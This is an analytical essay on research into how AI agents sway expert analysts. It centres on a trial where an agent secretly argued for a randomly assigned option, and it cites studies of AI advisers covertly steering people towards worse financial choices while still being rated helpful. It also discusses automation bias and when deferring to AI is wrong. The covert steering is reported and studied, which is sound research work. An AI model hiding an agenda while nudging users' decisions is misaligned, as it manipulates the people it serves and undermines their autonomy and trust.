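The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option, but to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, the German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). It did not lie to the participants about the data. A careful reader would have found a sound argument for one side, whereas in the physicians' trial the researchers planted errors that such a reader could catch.

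### What followed the coin

The researchers had registered four tests, meaning that they publicly recorded their plan for them.

| Registered test | Effect of the agent's lean | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the favoured option on the four analytical choices | +72 points | < .001 |
| Making the favoured final recommendation | +17 points | .069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | .110 |
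| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | < .001 |

They registered the plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Registration is meant to stop researchers from picking their tests to suit the results, so registering late gives less protection. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the weaker results.

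新智元 reports that participants who had already taken a side switched about 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. The effect was 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. Laypeople in the self-diagnosis experiment switched in 45.7% of cases after disagreement, so they were, if anything, less willing to change their minds than these professionals. Strong confirmation bias would have led the analysts to keep their first view, so it can't have been the main influence on their choices.

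Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But there were only 50 participants, and all had passed the same test, so only a large difference would have been visible. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) found signs that expertise matters among 20 professionals with a wider range of skill, who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Expertise may help people notice invalid work without making them less open to a valid argument for one of two good options.

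### How the leans reached the recommendation

The agent's lean in the final recommendation had a much smaller effect than its leans in the analysis. If the reported *p*-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point effect runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one.

But the agent may already have influenced the recommendation through the analysis. In an unregistered exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four analytical choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This is probably because an analyst who accepts the agent's measure, method, farms and weights gets an estimate that largely depends on those choices. If the estimate is above the threshold, extending the service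 is the obvious recommendation, and the agent can do little more to influence it.

The strength of the 82% as evidence depends on how the researchers made the prediction. If they worked out from the cooperative's data which leans would push the estimate above the threshold, the 82% comes from a fair test. If they fitted the prediction to the participants' recommendations, chance would have raised the figure. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, so there were about three participants for each. Predicting the majority recommendation for each outcome would then be right about 76% of the time even if the leans had no effect.

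The test of whether people would contradict their own estimate could have given the clearest evidence of automation bias. Someone who estimates a gain of 1% and then recommends extending the service because the agent favours it is overriding their own evidence. The 23-point effect is in the direction automation bias would produce, but it could easily be due to chance.

### Better code from the same agent

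Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

These percentages amount to six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Still, a difference this large suggests that the agent helped with the parts of the job that can be done wrongly. An analyst could therefore have produced a sounder analysis with the agent while largely following its random lean on choices with no right answer. A supervisor who checked only for mistakes would not detect the agent's influence on those choices.

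### What the analysts knew about the influence

After the task, participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The other 85% may still have been aware of the agent's influence. People who justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying who suggested them, and an analyst who had picked up the same argument from a colleague might not have mentioned the colleague either. Some of the arguments are also standard ones that participants may have known already. Researchers could test awareness more directly by asking participants how many of their choices would have been different if the agent had favoured the other option, then comparing their answers with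 the 72 in 100 that the trial implies.

Experts have failed to recognise such influence before. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices they showed to estate agents and students. The prices affected the estate agents' judgments as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

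People also seem to barely notice when an AI steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial and emotional decisions, each with one option designed to be the best. Advisers that covertly promoted a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on the financial decisions, yet about four in five people or more called those advisers helpful.

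Herdagdelen and colleagues call for ways to help experts recognise when they defer to AI, but recognition alone might change few decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks, saw an AI's ranking and could then revise their own. They acknowledged that the AI had influenced them but still moved towards its advice.

### Bias, persuasion or saved effort

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. Persuasion would be reasonable in many cases, because an honest argument for one of two good options is reason enough to choose it if you have no strong preference. Participants also could not have known that the agent's view was assigned at random, and could sensibly have taken it for a considered opinion.

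This defence works better for some of the choices than for others. Whether to use difference-in-differences is a technical question, and the agent might well know more about it than the analyst. But whether a small farm should count as much as a large one depends on what the cooperative is for, which statistical skill can't settle. If the agent's lean affected the weighting of farms as much as the choice of statistical method, it would be harder to explain the effect as respect for the agent's expertise. The 72-point figure combines all four choices, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

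Going along with the agent may also have saved participants effort, because it was already doing the coding and arguing with it takes time. They were working for a fictional client and had little to gain from a long discussion about weights.

AI advice also sways people when one option is plainly worse, so having equally good options can't fully explain its influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Paid human advisers had significantly less influence. The analysts' trial had no human adviser, so it can't show whether a persuasive colleague would have swayed the analysts as much.

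Changing how the agent behaves would help to separate the explanations. Each of these versions would still have a random lean.

| Change to the agent | What it would suggest if people followed the lean just as often |
|---|---|
| It gives the best case for both options before stating its lean | Hearing only one side was not the main cause |
| It states its lean without any reasons | People go by the agent's preference, whatever its arguments |
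| It runs both analyses before the participant chooses | Saved effort was not the main cause |

An agent that presented both options evenly would add a baseline by showing what informed analysts choose without being steered. It would resemble tools that show people evidence without a recommendation.

IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest agents should give the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may do little on its own, because participants who had already taken a side still gave it up most of the time when the agent argued against it.

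The experiment set each agent's lean at random, but in ordinary use a popular model may lean the same way for everyone. The researchers warn that this could create a false consensus. In the invented example, 70% of analysts working alone would choose crop per hectare, but 77% would choose crop per dollar if all their agents favoured it. Someone comparing their reports might then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

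### Whether deferring is wrong in itself

If both options are defensible, following the agent needn't harm anyone. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that some deference is wrong for reasons other than harm. They call automation bias weak when people follow a system without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it, which they regard as a kind of negligence. It is strong when people have seen the contrary evidence, or reached a contrary judgment of their own, and defer anyway. Most of the paper is about the strong kind, to which they have two objections.

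One argument from Jovchevski and colleagues is that deferring to an AI system compromises people's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist believes that a lung nodule needs follow-up because its edges are irregular and the patient has smoked for years, but discharges the patient because the system, which has more authority, classified the nodule as benign. The radiologist is acting against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure and sincerely thinks the system is the better judge. That person is still acting on their own beliefs, though their autonomy becomes doubtful if they keep trusting the system however many errors they see. Employers can add to the problem by requiring a long justification whenever staff depart from the system's advice, because staff may then stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

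The other objection is that a person who can defend a decision only by saying that the system is usually right has not done their duty. Where lives or livelihoods are at stake, organisations keep a person involved so that someone will weigh the reasons in the particular case and answer for the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider an error by a person who defers in this way more troubling than the same error by a system that openly had the authority to decide.

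Both objections are about how a person decides, so they seem to apply even when the decision turns out well. (Jovchevski and colleagues don't press the point that far, since they look for wrong outcomes to tell whether trust was excessive.)

The obvious reply is that it's rational to defer to a reliable source. If a system diagnoses 95 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 80, then 15 fewer patients get a wrong diagnosis when the doctor always defers. Few of them would prefer a wrong diagnosis just because the doctor reached it independently. The system's record is also relevant to each patient, because it indicates how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

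Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational when a system is reliably much better than people at something people can't check, and that human intervention may then even be undesirable. The dispute is mainly about cases where the person has a specific reason to doubt the system's advice. In another of their examples, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with such incomes, but defers because it has generally been accurate. Someone who defers only to reliable sources should hesitate here too, because the system's general accuracy is weak evidence that it is right about this applicant.

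An agent's reliability is a much weaker defense of deferring to it on the analysts' choices, because an agent with a good record of writing sound code still can't have a record of being right about how much small farms should count. The objections to deference don't fit the analysts neatly either. Jovchevski and colleagues define deference as treating a judgment as more credible just because of who or what it comes from, and an analyst who found the agent's argument convincing wasn't doing that. Most could also give reasons for their choices. But if the agent had leaned the other way, most would have chosen the other option and presumably given the agent's reasons for that one.

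Jovchevski and colleagues propose countering excessive trust with prompts that make people reflect on their decision and explicit signals that a particular output may be unreliable. For the cooperative, a useful signal might be a note that the estimated gain falls below the board's threshold if large farms count for more. Similarly, the data scientist Turner (2026) writes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. An analyst who explained this to the board would also let it decide what it meant by productivity.
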